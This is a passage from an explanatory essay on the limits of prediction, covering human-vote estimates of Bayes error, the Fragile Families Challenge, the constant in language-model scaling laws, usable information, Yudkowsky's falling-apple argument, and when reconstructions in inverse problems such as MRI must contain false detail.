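The models' errors are measured against the datasets' original labels, which the voters did not produce. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the test sets and that non-expert voters added noise. Whatever the causes, a developer who had accepted 28% as the limit for Fashion-MNIST would have stopped improving the model far too early.

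People can also do much worse than the input allows even when the image is sharp. If fifty people glanced at a photograph of a jar in which every sweet is visible and had to say whether the number of sweets was odd or even, about half would probably say odd. That split would suggest a Bayes error near 50%, but a program that counts the sweets can get every jar right.

Agreement among people can be just as misleading. If everyone reads a smeared digit as a 3, the estimated error is zero, even if 40% of the writers who produce such a smear meant an 8. The votes estimate the chance that another person will say "3", which may differ from the chance that the writer meant a 3. To measure human error, the tester needs answers from a source other than the people being tested, such as the writers themselves or, in medicine, a later biopsy.

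A fair comparison also requires that people and the model receive the same input. A radiologist who knows the patient's age and symptoms has information that the X-ray alone may lack. Her error rate could be lower than the Bayes error for the X-ray, in which case it would not be an upper bound on that error.

Votes are most appropriate when the target is itself a human judgement, such as whether a reader would call a comment angry, but they still have to measure the right thing. Jeong and colleagues used a large collection of film ratings, from half a star to five stars, to estimate a Bayes error of about 31% for predicting from a film alone whether a viewer likes it. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated each film's average as the probability that a viewer likes it. A film that every viewer gave three stars would therefore get a probability of 0.56, although its viewers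 agree completely. Some of the 31% probably reflects lukewarm opinion rather than uncertainty about what viewers think.

The rate at which two annotators disagree can be higher than the limit. Suppose that 90% of readers would call a comment angry. Two randomly chosen readers disagree 18% of the time, but a model that always predicts "angry" is wrong for only 10% of readers. Predicting one reader's label from another's has the same error rate as predicting it from the nearest neighbour's label with unlimited data, so the Cover–Hart bounds apply here too. If annotators disagree on 18% of comments overall, the lowest possible error in predicting a reader's label is between 10% and 18%.

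## Can a more capable model pass a limit at which earlier ones stopped?

When nobody can estimate the Bayes error well, people tend to infer a limit from a plateau, where many good models score about the same and none scores higher. The models may have reached the limit, or they may share a weakness, such as too few training examples. A single better model shows that a plateau was not the limit, as when a model for reading carbonised scrolls beat one trained at a coarser resolution. Confirming that a plateau is the limit is harder, because it requires working out the true probabilities from the way the data arose, as one can for the smeared digit.

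### The Fragile Families Challenge

Matthew Salganik and colleagues describe a well-known plateau from sociology in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave competing teams data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 survey variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes for each family when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams saw these outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept the rest for scoring.

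The score was R², the share of squared error that a model removes compared with always answering the training average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the predictions}}{\text{squared error of the training average}}.$$

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. Of the 160 teams, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 shrinks the typical error by only 11%, because the square root of 0.8 is 0.89. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple regression that the organisers fitted with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an age-nine measure of the outcome or something close to it.

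The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The error depended strongly on which family was being predicted and only weakly on the method. This is good evidence that a more sophisticated algorithm would not have predicted much more accurately from the same data.

The teams' agreement is weaker evidence that the survey answers contain no more information, because every team learned from the same 2,121 families, some of whose outcomes were missing. The survey had about six variables for every family. If grades depend on a particular combination of two answers, there are nearly 84 million pairs of variables to search, and with so few families a huge number of useless pairs will look predictive by chance. The patient records with 2,000 numbers each had the same problem, and if 160 teams had competed on them, they might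 well have agreed on a score far from the limit.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues later looked for the causes of the errors. They combined in-depth interviews with 40 of the families with a mathematical split of the prediction error into two parts. Irreducible error is the variance that remains when a model makes the best possible use of the survey, and learning error is the distance between the actual model and that best one. Some irreducible error comes from events after the last survey. A parent's illness when the child is 13 may affect the child's grades, but no answer given at age nine can record it. The rest comes from things the survey didn't ask about or measured badly.

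The interviews make it plausible that much of the missing accuracy was unavailable to any model, but 40 conversations are not enough to estimate how much. The limit also applies only to predictions made from this survey, not to predictions about the children's lives in general. A questionnaire at age 14 would include the parent's illness, which would lower the minimum error a model could reach.

### The constant in the scaling laws

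Language models offer a different kind of limit, one that researchers extrapolate before any model reaches it. A *scaling law* is a curve that predicts a model's log loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The most widely used one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

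Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the network and *D* is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As both grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero and only *E* remains, so many people read *E* as the irreducible uncertainty of text. The DeepMind team's value for *E* was 1.69 *nats* per token. A nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

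The team estimated *E* by fitting a curve rather than measuring it. They trained more than 400 models, then used software to find the values of *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β that brought the curve closest to the measured losses. *E* is the value the fitted curve approaches as it is extended indefinitely, and small errors in the measurements can change it a lot.

Suppose each tenfold increase in model size halves the distance to a floor of 2, so that three models have losses of 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. The loss drops by 0.25 and then by 0.125. If each later drop is also half the one before, the remaining drops add up to 0.125, which gives the correct floor of 2. Now suppose the largest model was slightly unlucky in training and scored 2.14. The second drop is then only 0.11, so the curve seems to flatten sooner. If later drops keep shrinking by the new ratio, 0.11 to 0.25, the estimated floor is 2.05.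 If the model was lucky and scored 2.11, the same method gives 1.93. A difference of 0.03 in one measurement changes the estimate by 0.12. More models would make the estimate steadier, but only if the fitted curve has the right shape.

In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published plot, fitted the same formula again and estimated the floor at *E* = 1.82 nats. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original fit puts the loss 0.25 nats above the floor, and the new fit puts it 0.16 above. The new fit therefore reduces the estimated room for improvement by more than a third. An earlier OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), fitted curves with no constant, so they fall towards zero, although the researchers expected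 real losses to level off at some point.

Even a perfect fit would give the limit only for the kind of model in the experiment. DeepMind's models could use only about the previous 2,000 tokens. If a detective novel names the murderer's brother on page 1 and mentions him again on page 200, such a model cannot use the first mention to predict the second, however large it is. Its limit therefore includes uncertainty that a model with a longer context could remove.

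*Know Your Limits* (2025) tries to estimate the entropy of text more directly. It trains one network to compress a whole passage into a compact code and another to predict the passage token by token using that code. The code captures much of the passage's entropy, and the method also gives estimates for single tokens. But compression only shows that the text fits into a certain number of bits. A better method might need fewer, so the result is again an upper bound on the entropy.

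### Falling loss in 2026

OpenAI's record of its own models, which Pachocki published in November 2026, contains a plateau that ended. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same pretraining loss. Loss then began to fall with GPT-5.3 and was far lower for GPT-6.2. Anyone who had taken the long flat stretch for the entropy of code would have been wrong. (There was already a hint in early 2025, when the unusually large GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did later.)

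Cotra and Denain calculated yearly falls in loss that mean the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose by about 2% a year until early 2026 and by about 17% a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, where the typical probability is about one half.

Each lower loss reduces the upper bound on the entropy of this code, within sampling error. But past losses don't establish a lower bound, so the rapid decline in loss could continue for years or stop with the next model.

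The speed itself is hard to interpret because the chart plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see loss plotted against training compute. If OpenAI began to spend much more on each training run, loss could fall faster over time while still following an old scaling law with the same constant. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, similarly suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it had not been able to use before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms, and the bend in METR's plot falls close to that date. If gw is right, the earlier plateau came from OpenAI's engineering problems and had little to do with the information in code.

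The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Don't Worry About the Vase calls possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the chart does not correct for this, it makes the plateau after GPT-4 look flatter than it was.

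Companies can't be compared by loss per token because their tokenizers split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000 nats. If one tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, the losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. The floor per token changes in the same proportion, so a figure such as 1.69 can't be interpreted without knowing which tokenizer was used.

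Even if loss reached a floor, models could still become more capable. Pretraining loss measures a network's immediate guess at the next token. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, stresses that the curve leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write working code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that among open-weight reasoning models whose underlying networks had equal perplexity, scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

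Average loss can also hide errors that matter. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1% instead of 99% at one place in every 10,000, its average loss rises by less than 0.0005 nats, yet an error at that token may make a proof or a program fail. Larsen and colleagues describe the opposite case, a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity.

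### Readers with limited computing power

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 could work through a problem at length before answering. Shannon's measures of information don't account for this difference, but two newer theories do, by assuming that the reader has limited computing power.

Yilun Xu and colleagues define *usable information* in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Let *V* be the set of prediction rules that a reader can use, such as all linear formulas or all programs that finish within a second. Let H_V(*Y* | *X*) be the lowest expected log loss that any rule in *V* reaches when it predicts the target *Y* from the input *X*, and let H_V(*Y*) be the lowest it reaches without the input. The usable information is the difference:

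$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

If *V* contains every possible rule, this equals the ordinary mutual information. With a smaller *V* it can be much lower.

Suppose a staircase has a switch at each end, and its lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The two positions determine whether the lamp is on, so they have one bit of mutual information with it. Let *V* be the rules that multiply each switch position by a weight, add the results and a constant, and turn the sum into a probability. Neither switch alone predicts the lamp, and no choice of weights does better than answering 50% every time, so the usable information is zero.

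Suppose a technician adds a third number to the input, which is 1 if both switches are up and 0 otherwise. The rule "first switch plus second switch minus twice the third number" gives 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. By scaling up the weights, the reader can bring the usable information arbitrarily close to one bit, even though the technician computed the third number from the switches alone, without looking at the lamp.

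This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which concerns the best possible reader. That reader could already work out the lamp's state from the two switches, so it learned nothing from the third number. The limited reader gained because somebody else did a calculation that it could not do. The denoising step helped Turgeman and Tirer's classifier in a similar way when there were few training examples.

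A message encrypted with a public key is the extreme case. In some common systems, that key is the product of two very large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can read the whole message. The primes can be computed from their product with no other information, but without them, a reader with a realistic amount of time gets practically no usable information from the ciphertext.

Finzi and colleagues ask the related question of how much a limited reader can learn from a dataset when no particular target is given. A dataset can be described by a program that assigns probabilities to possible data, followed by the actual data encoded using those probabilities. A longer program can shorten the encoded data. Among the programs that run within a time limit, Finzi and colleagues choose the one that gives the smallest total length. The length of that program, called *epiplexity*, measures the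 structure that the reader can learn. The expected length of the encoded data, called *time-bounded entropy*, measures what still looks random to that reader.

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer output, for example 256 bits into a million. A reader with unlimited time could try every seed, so for that reader the output contains at most 256 bits of entropy. A reader with limited time can't distinguish a good generator's output from a million fair coin tosses, and the best program available to that reader models it that way. This program is very short, so epiplexity is close to zero. The data encoded with it take about a million bits, so time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits.

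Very repetitive text has low entropy and low epiplexity. Pictures of animals have high epiplexity, because a model can learn a lot about fur, legs and lighting from them. Shuffling their pixels at random removes almost all of that epiplexity, although the shuffled pictures still have high entropy. Finzi and colleagues give a rough measure of epiplexity, which is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. If the loss starts at 5 nats per token and falls in a straight line to 3 over a billion tokens, the area is a billion nats. On a file of random passwords, the loss hardly falls, so the area is near zero.

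Under this theory, computation can create information for a limited reader. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so in Shannon's terms the trained network contains hardly anything new. But no person or machine can read the best moves directly off the rules, and AlphaZero's long training computation put many of them into a usable form. The order of the data also matters. Language models learn English better forwards than backwards, although the total entropy is the same in both directions. In Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules switch squares on a grid on and off, a reader who can't simulate every step can still learn about "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid but don't appear in the rules.

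The constant in a scaling law combines uncertainty that more computation could remove with uncertainty that no model can remove. If a page reads "48,271 × 69,621 =", the next digits have a conditional entropy of zero, but a network that must answer at once may be almost as uncertain about some of them as about random digits. A model that does the multiplication first can predict every digit. Extra computation won't help a model predict the result of a coin toss that the page is about to report. A more capable model can pass a plateau caused by the first kind of uncertainty but not one caused by the second, and the loss alone does not show how much of each remains.

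### Gravity from a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with an accompanying argument, makes one of the boldest claims about how far computation could go with very little data. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagines a world of exceptionally intelligent people who receive a message in flickering stars, one bit per second. After seven weeks they have about four million bits, which form a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and then a third. By then physicists have worked out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and have begun to infer its laws of motion. To avoid fooling themselves, they show new students only the first 32 rows of a picture and check how well their theories predict the other 224.

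Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". He adds that it might guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

He accepts that there is a limit. One bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses, and a bit unrelated to a quantity provides no information about it. But he argues that this limit is far above what people achieve. He illustrates this with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives shorter programs a higher prior, and updates them all by Bayes' rule. With the infinite computing power this method needs,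 one could simulate every universe with simple laws and look for those in which a camera records exactly these frames.

A computational physicist replied in a 2023 essay that far too many laws fit the frames. Three frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart give three heights of the apple, from which one can calculate a single acceleration. They can't show that the acceleration is constant, because any three heights fit some constant acceleration exactly. More frames would help test whether it is constant, but soon each one would add nothing new. A constant acceleration also has many possible causes. For example, the camera could be in a rocket that is speeding up, or the ground could pull on everything with a fixed force.

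Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other with a force that falls with the square of the distance. The frames show no sign of this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a light draught would push them billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and an apparatus shielded from air currents. The apple in the frames falls because of the Earth, which has more than 10²⁵ times its mass and is almost entirely out of view. A learner that prefers simple explanations has little reason to assume that such a large mass exists.

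General relativity is even harder to infer from webcam pictures, because its predictions differ from Newton's by about one part in a billion at the Earth's surface, and one pixel might cover a millimetre. Astronomers noticed the difference in the orbit of Mercury, which drifts by 43 arcseconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts.

Bayes' rule shows why the number of bits in the frames does not decide the dispute. An uncompressed webcam frame of 1280 by 720 pixels contains 22 million bits. Suppose the shortest program for relativity is 1,000 bits longer than the one for a constant downward pull. Relativity then starts with a prior 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller, and the frames would have to provide 1,000 bits of evidence for it to make the two equally likely. If both programs predict the pixels equally well, the frames provide no evidence for either over the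 other, and a million more of the same kind would leave the odds unchanged.

Yudkowsky's best answer is that a hypothesis has to explain the whole picture, including the apple, the grass and the camera. A few simple laws that give rise to all of them might make a shorter program than a list of shapes and colours. This argument could well favour rich theories of matter over a rule that only describes falling. It gives less support to relativity, because an apple's structure depends on chemistry, and Newtonian gravity with the same chemistry would produce practically the same picture.

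Commenters on LessWrong argued over how much a single picture reveals. One thought a patient programmer could make a good start. A file with 921,600 pixels has only 117 possible row lengths, and at the right one each pixel closely resembles the pixel below it. A short program that traces light rays through a three-dimensional scene would then describe a red ball over a green plane better than a program that draws flat shapes. The ray-tracing program needs geometry but no physics. After that, colour fringes from the lens might reveal something about light.

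Others objected that this programmer already knows the answer. They argued that a mind that has never encountered sunlight or lenses would have no reason to pick out those ideas from countless others. One of them, an engineer, gave the example of a machine recording in which a four-byte value appears every 20 bytes and changes slowly. Anyone can find that pattern and use it to compress the file, but the pattern does not show whether the value is a temperature or a position. Cameras often store pictures in compressed or undocumented formats, which makes even finding a pattern harder. Both sides agreed that no realistic reader could make sense of a properly encrypted file.

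The pictures of an apple and of grass in the physicist's essay were computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that inferred relativity from them would have been wrong about the process that made them. The commenter who expected a good start replied that a photograph from a real sensor contains more traces of physics than a rendered image. That may be true, but the learner must first know which kind of image it has, and it has to get that information from somewhere other than the image.

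Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky claimed. He wrote that relativity would be under consideration, while the physicist argued against the stronger reading that the frames would make it probable. The weaker reading is hard to deny, but it has little to do with the apple, because Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory before the first frame arrives. Given the physicist's evidence, the stronger reading fails unless the fine detail of the picture somehow favours relativity, and nobody in the exchange showed how it would.

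A current language model could easily name general relativity when shown a picture of an apple in mid-air. It would use the picture only to recognise that something is falling, and would take the physics from its training text, which rests on centuries of experiments and astronomical records. Testing Yudkowsky's claim would require a learner with no exposure to human physics, and a comparison of the probabilities it gave to rival laws before and after it saw the frames.

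## What can be recovered from incomplete measurements?

Working out a law of motion from three webcam frames is an extreme case of an *inverse problem*, in which the task is to infer a cause from an observed effect. In the *forward problem*, the task is to predict the effect from the cause. A physicist who knows exactly what a patient's head contains can calculate the signals an MRI scanner will record, but a hospital has the signals and wants a picture of the head. Forward problems are usually easier because a cause has only one effect (apart from noise), while many causes may have the same effect.

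In the early twentieth century, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem. A solution must exist, there must be only one, and it must change continuously with the data. An *ill-posed inverse problem* fails at least one of these conditions. People also use the term when the solution changes continuously with the data but a tiny measurement error can change it greatly.

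### Two parcels on one scale

Suppose a shop assistant puts two parcels on a scale together and it reads 10 kg. The parcels could weigh 5 kg each, or 2 and 8, or 9 and 1. Moving a kilogram of goods from one parcel to the other changes the difference between their weights by 2 kg, but the scale still reads 10. The assistant can conclude that the difference is at most 10 kg, since neither weight can be negative, but can't learn anything else about it from the reading.

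Any more definite answer has to come from a prior. If the assistant knows that the sender always ships identical parcels, each one weighs 5 kg. If the sender always ships a machine with a spare part half as heavy, the parcels weigh 6.67 and 3.33 kg. Both answers match the reading exactly, so the assistant can't use the reading to tell which is right.

This problem has too many solutions, but it can also have none. If the assistant weighs the parcels again and the scale reads 10.1, no pair of weights fits both readings exactly. The lack of an exact solution is easy to fix by looking for the weights that come closest to fitting both readings.

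Instability, where a small error in the measurements causes a large error in the answer, is more troublesome. Suppose a second, faulty scale counts the second parcel at 1.01 times its weight. Two parcels of 5 kg then give 10 kg on the first scale and 10.05 kg on the second. These readings determine both weights, because the second parcel weighs 100 times the difference between them. But if the second scale reads 20 grams too high, at 10.07 kg, the same calculation gives 7 kg for the second parcel and 3 kg for the first, so both weights are wrong by 2 kg.

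An MRI scanner has several receiver coils, each with its own pattern of sensitivity, and software can use the differences between them to fill in measurements that the scanner skipped to save time. *Integrated Three-Dimensional MR Neurography* (Lee, Lee and Jung) explains that filling in measurements this way amplifies noise, and does so more as the scanner skips more.

*Regularisation* stabilises the answer by adding a preference among possible answers. A common version, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, favours small numbers. For the parcels, it looks for the weights *x*₁ and *x*₂ that minimise

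$$(x_1 + x_2 - 10)^2 + (x_1 + 1.01\,x_2 - 10.07)^2 + \lambda\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2).$$

The first two terms measure how badly the weights fit the readings, and λ sets the strength of the preference. With λ = 0.01, the answer is 4.98 and 5.01 kg. That is nearly correct if the parcels weigh 5 kg each and the second scale was off by 20 grams. However, parcels of 3 and 7 kg would give the same readings on accurate scales, and the regularised answer would then be wrong by about 2 kg for each parcel. Regularisation makes the answer stable, but its accuracy depends on how well the preference suits the parcels.

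With only the first scale, choosing the answer with the most zeros would give a different result, with all 10 kg in one parcel. *Compressed sensing*, which some MRI scanners use, applies a similar preference to images by looking for a description in which most of the numbers are zero. Lee and colleagues describe how the scanner skips measurements in an irregular pattern, so that the gaps cause errors that resemble noise instead of ghostly copies of the anatomy. Software then removes those errors while keeping the image consistent with the measurements.

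### The null space

When every measurement is a weighted sum of the unknowns, as with the parcels, the *null space* is the set of changes to the unknowns that leave all the measurements the same. For two parcels on one scale, it consists of every transfer of weight from one parcel to the other. With *n* unknowns and *m* measurements, there are at least *n* − *m* independent changes like this. For example, shrinking a picture of a digit from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 turns 784 numbers into 144, so at least 640 independent changes to the original don't change the small picture.

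An MRI scanner measures how strongly various wave patterns, some broad and some fine, contribute to the picture. A fast scan skips many of these patterns. Any detail made up only of skipped patterns lies in the null space, which means it has no effect on the measurements.

Most changes in the null space would make a picture of a brain look like static, which is easy to rule out. But two realistic pictures can also differ only by such a change, for example a brain with a small cyst and the same brain without it. Both produce the same measurements, so comparing them with the measurements cannot reveal which is right. The same kind of ambiguity can affect pictures that AI reconstructs from brain recordings and letters that it finds in scans of scrolls.

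### Blurred averages and sharp guesses

Many modern programs use a neural network to estimate what the measurements are missing. Developers give the network many pairs of incomplete measurements and complete originals, then adjust it until its reconstructions are close to the originals. When the measurements don't determine a detail, the network can only rely on what was common in those examples.

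Suppose every shipment contains one parcel of 2 kg and one of 8 kg, in random order, so the scale always reads 10 kg. As with the eye photograph, the average has the lowest expected squared error, so a network trained to minimise that error predicts "5 and 5", a shipment that never occurs. Its squared errors add up to 18. Guessing the order at random is right half the time, but the squared errors add up to 72 when the guess is wrong, so the average is 36. The same averaging blurs pictures. If a sharp edge could be in any of several places, the average of the possibilities is a gradual shift from dark to light.

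People generally prefer sharp pictures. A program can produce one by choosing among the possible originals, but it will often choose wrongly. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) shows that this conflict is general. It defines *distortion* as the average dissimilarity between a reconstruction and its original, and measures *perceptual quality* by comparing the statistics of all of a program's reconstructions with those of natural images. Beyond a certain limit, no program can improve one without worsening the other, whichever measure of distortion is used, so minimising distortion can make pictures look worse.

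Perceptual quality in this sense has little to do with whether an image is accurate. A program that ignored the scanner's measurements and returned random brain scans of other people would have perfect perceptual quality.

For squared error, Freirich and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact shape of the boundary:

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\; 0\}\big)^2.$$

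Here *P* is the maximum allowed distance between the population of reconstructions and the population of originals, measured as the smallest root-mean-square change that would turn one into the other. *D*\* is the error of the averaged reconstruction, *P*\* is the distance between the population of averages and the originals, and *D*(*P*) is the lowest possible error for a given *P*. For the parcels, *D*\* is 18 and *P*\* is √18, or 4.24. Perfect realism means *P* = 0, so the lowest possible error is 18 + 18 = 36, the same as for the random guess.

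Perfect realism at most doubles the squared error, because it adds *P*\*² to the minimum error *D*\*, and *P*\*² cannot be larger than *D*\*. *P*\*² is the smallest mean squared change that turns the averages into the originals. Matching each original with its own average is one way to do this, and it gives a mean squared change of *D*\*.

The formula also shows that the first steps towards realism add little error. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) describes the best programs between the two ends of the boundary as interpolations. With the parcels, such a program could guess the order but move only halfway from the average towards that guess, answering "3.5 and 6.5". Its average squared error is 22.5, so going halfway to realistic shipments adds a quarter of the error that going all the way would add.

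Compressing a picture into a small file forces a similar choice, because the file cannot hold every detail. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli extended Shannon's theory of compression to include realism. Shannon's theory gives the lowest possible distortion for a given file size, and the extended version gives the lowest possible distortion when the output must also meet a required level of realism.

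*Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) connects realism with *hallucination*, meaning realistic but false detail that the input did not determine. It proves a trade-off between perceptual quality and uncertainty about the original, especially for images with many pixels, and derives the trade-off between perceptual quality and distortion from it. In tests, results from programs that enlarge small photographs followed the predicted pattern. However, the theory measures hallucination by uncertainty and does not count false objects in individual pictures.

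### When false details are unavoidable

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a program must produce false details. It assumes that the noise never exceeds a known size, ε, and that there is a definite set of realistic originals. The *feasible set* of a measurement is the set of all realistic originals that agree with it to within the noise. The *diameter* of this set is the largest distance between any two of its members.

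Suppose that realistic parcels weigh between 2 and 8 kg and that the scale is exact. Let the distance between two answers be the difference in the weight they give for the first parcel. If the scale reads 10, the first parcel can weigh anything from 2 to 8 kg, so the diameter is 6. For a reading of 6 it can weigh from 2 to 4 kg, and the diameter is 2. For a reading of 4 both parcels must weigh 2 kg, and the diameter is 0. The *worst-case kernel size* is the largest diameter that any measurement can produce, here 6. ("Kernel" is another name for the null space.)

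No program can have a worst-case error smaller than half the worst-case kernel size. When the scale reads 10, the program has to give the same answer whether the first parcel weighs 2 kg or 8 kg, so it must be wrong by at least 3 kg in one of those cases. An answer of 5 kg is never wrong by more than 3 kg, so the limit can be reached. Unlike the Bayes error, this limit depends only on which originals are possible, not on how common each one is.

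Engineers often check a reconstruction by running it through the forward problem and comparing the result with the actual measurements. If they agree to within the noise level ε, the reconstruction is *consistent*. This check catches some errors, but a false detail in a consistent reconstruction has little effect on the measurements. The true original and the reconstruction each agree with the measurements to within ε, so their noise-free measurements can differ by at most 2ε.

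The main theorem describes exactly when a program transfers a false detail to an original. Take a program whose reconstructions are always realistic and consistent, and a detail at least twice as large as some chosen error. The program falsely adds the detail to an original, for a given range of noise, if and only if it is accurate to within that error on the original that really has the detail, for the corresponding range of noise. (It must also reproduce the detail perfectly for at least one pattern of noise.)

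This happens because both originals can lead to the same data. With slightly different patterns of noise, a head with a cyst and a head without one can produce identical signals. A program that correctly draws the cyst from those signals must also draw it for the patient who has none. The theorem also gives testers a way to look for this kind of hallucination without knowing the truth about a new patient. They need only find a known image that the program reconstructs very accurately and a realistic variant that would produce almost the same measurements.

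Another theorem shows that small false details are inevitable for programs with properties that developers normally want. Suppose a program returns one realistic, consistent image for a measurement whose feasible set has a diameter of 6. At least one feasible original is at least 3 away from that image. If that original is the true one, the reconstruction contains a false detail, which may be an addition or an omission. More generally, for any positive diameter and any size below half of it, the program makes an error of that size on some possible original.

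The result also covers programs whose output hardly changes when the noise changes, even if they are not consistent. Developers often add noise to training examples to make a network stable in this way. Iagaru and colleagues point out that this training does not protect against hallucinations.

The theorem does not apply to a blurred average, because that isn't a realistic image. It also does not apply to a consistent program that returns a sufficiently wide range of images for each measurement, but neither the average nor the range gives a radiologist a single sharp picture.

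The worst-case kernel size is also an upper limit on the error of any program whose output is always realistic and consistent with the measurements. If an error of that size is too small to matter medically, the program is safe for this purpose, provided that the set of realistic originals includes the patient's.

### Two ways to look for ambiguous details

Iagaru and colleagues offer two methods for applying the theory. The first, which needs no reconstruction program, searches a collection of complete images for those that would have produced a new measurement, to within the noise. It then finds the two matching images that are furthest apart and shows them to a person, who can judge whether the difference matters. Half the distance between them is a lower limit on the worst-case error of any reconstruction program.

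If the collection lacks some realistic images, the method may miss the most different pair, so the distance it finds can be smaller than the true diameter but never larger. This distance approaches the true diameter as the collection grows, as long as the collection has a chance of including every kind of realistic image. If no image in the collection matches the new measurement, the method gives no result.

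The second method checks one detail of one reconstruction. A radiologist might want to know whether the software could have missed a cyst. She pastes a cyst from another scan into the reconstruction, and software removes the part of that change that would affect the measurements. With the parcels, this would mean replacing a change of +3 and −1 kg with one of +2 and −2 kg, which leaves the total the same. If the edited picture still shows a realistic cyst, she cannot tell from the measurements whether there is one. If the removal has ruined the cyst, it would have shown up in the measurements, and she can trust the reconstruction on this point.

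The pasting method works only if the forward problem is known and linear, meaning that each measurement is a weighted sum of the pixels. Someone also has to choose which details to test.

### Digits, brain scans and satellite images

The researchers first tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 pictures of handwritten digits. They blurred the pictures and shrank them from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12. Then they trained the same kind of network to restore the originals three times, once with no noise, once with noise of size 0.3 and once with noise of size 0.6. They left all 1s, 3s and 4s out of training to test whether the networks could restore digits they had not been trained on.

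Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test pictures almost perfectly and without hallucinations, including the digits missing from its training. No two pictures in the collection shrink to the same small picture, so the worst-case kernel size was zero. But the closest small pictures differed by only 0.2 to 0.4, so noise of size 0.3 could hide the difference between some of them. The network with noise of 0.3 invented some details, and the one with noise of 0.6 invented more and worse ones.

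In one case the network with the most noise turned a 4 into a 9. Where the two digits differ, its error was about 0.90 per pixel, compared with 0.37 for a 7 that it restored well. When the researchers shrank that same 9 and added noise in 50 different ways, the network restored the 9 correctly every time. The main theorem describes this combination of accuracy on one original and a false detail on another.

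The lack of 4s in the training set probably contributed to this mistake. A network trained on many 9s and no 4s is likely to choose a 9 when noise makes the two hard to distinguish. Including 4s might have made the network correct more often, but it would still have had to guess whenever both digits fitted the small picture.

For MRI, the researchers simulated scans eight times as fast as normal, using more than 16,500 brain images from the public fastMRI collection, and reconstructed the images with a standard network. The automatic search found no useful pairs, because even the two most similar sets of measurements differed by more than noise. The network could still reconstruct the details that distinguished those two images.

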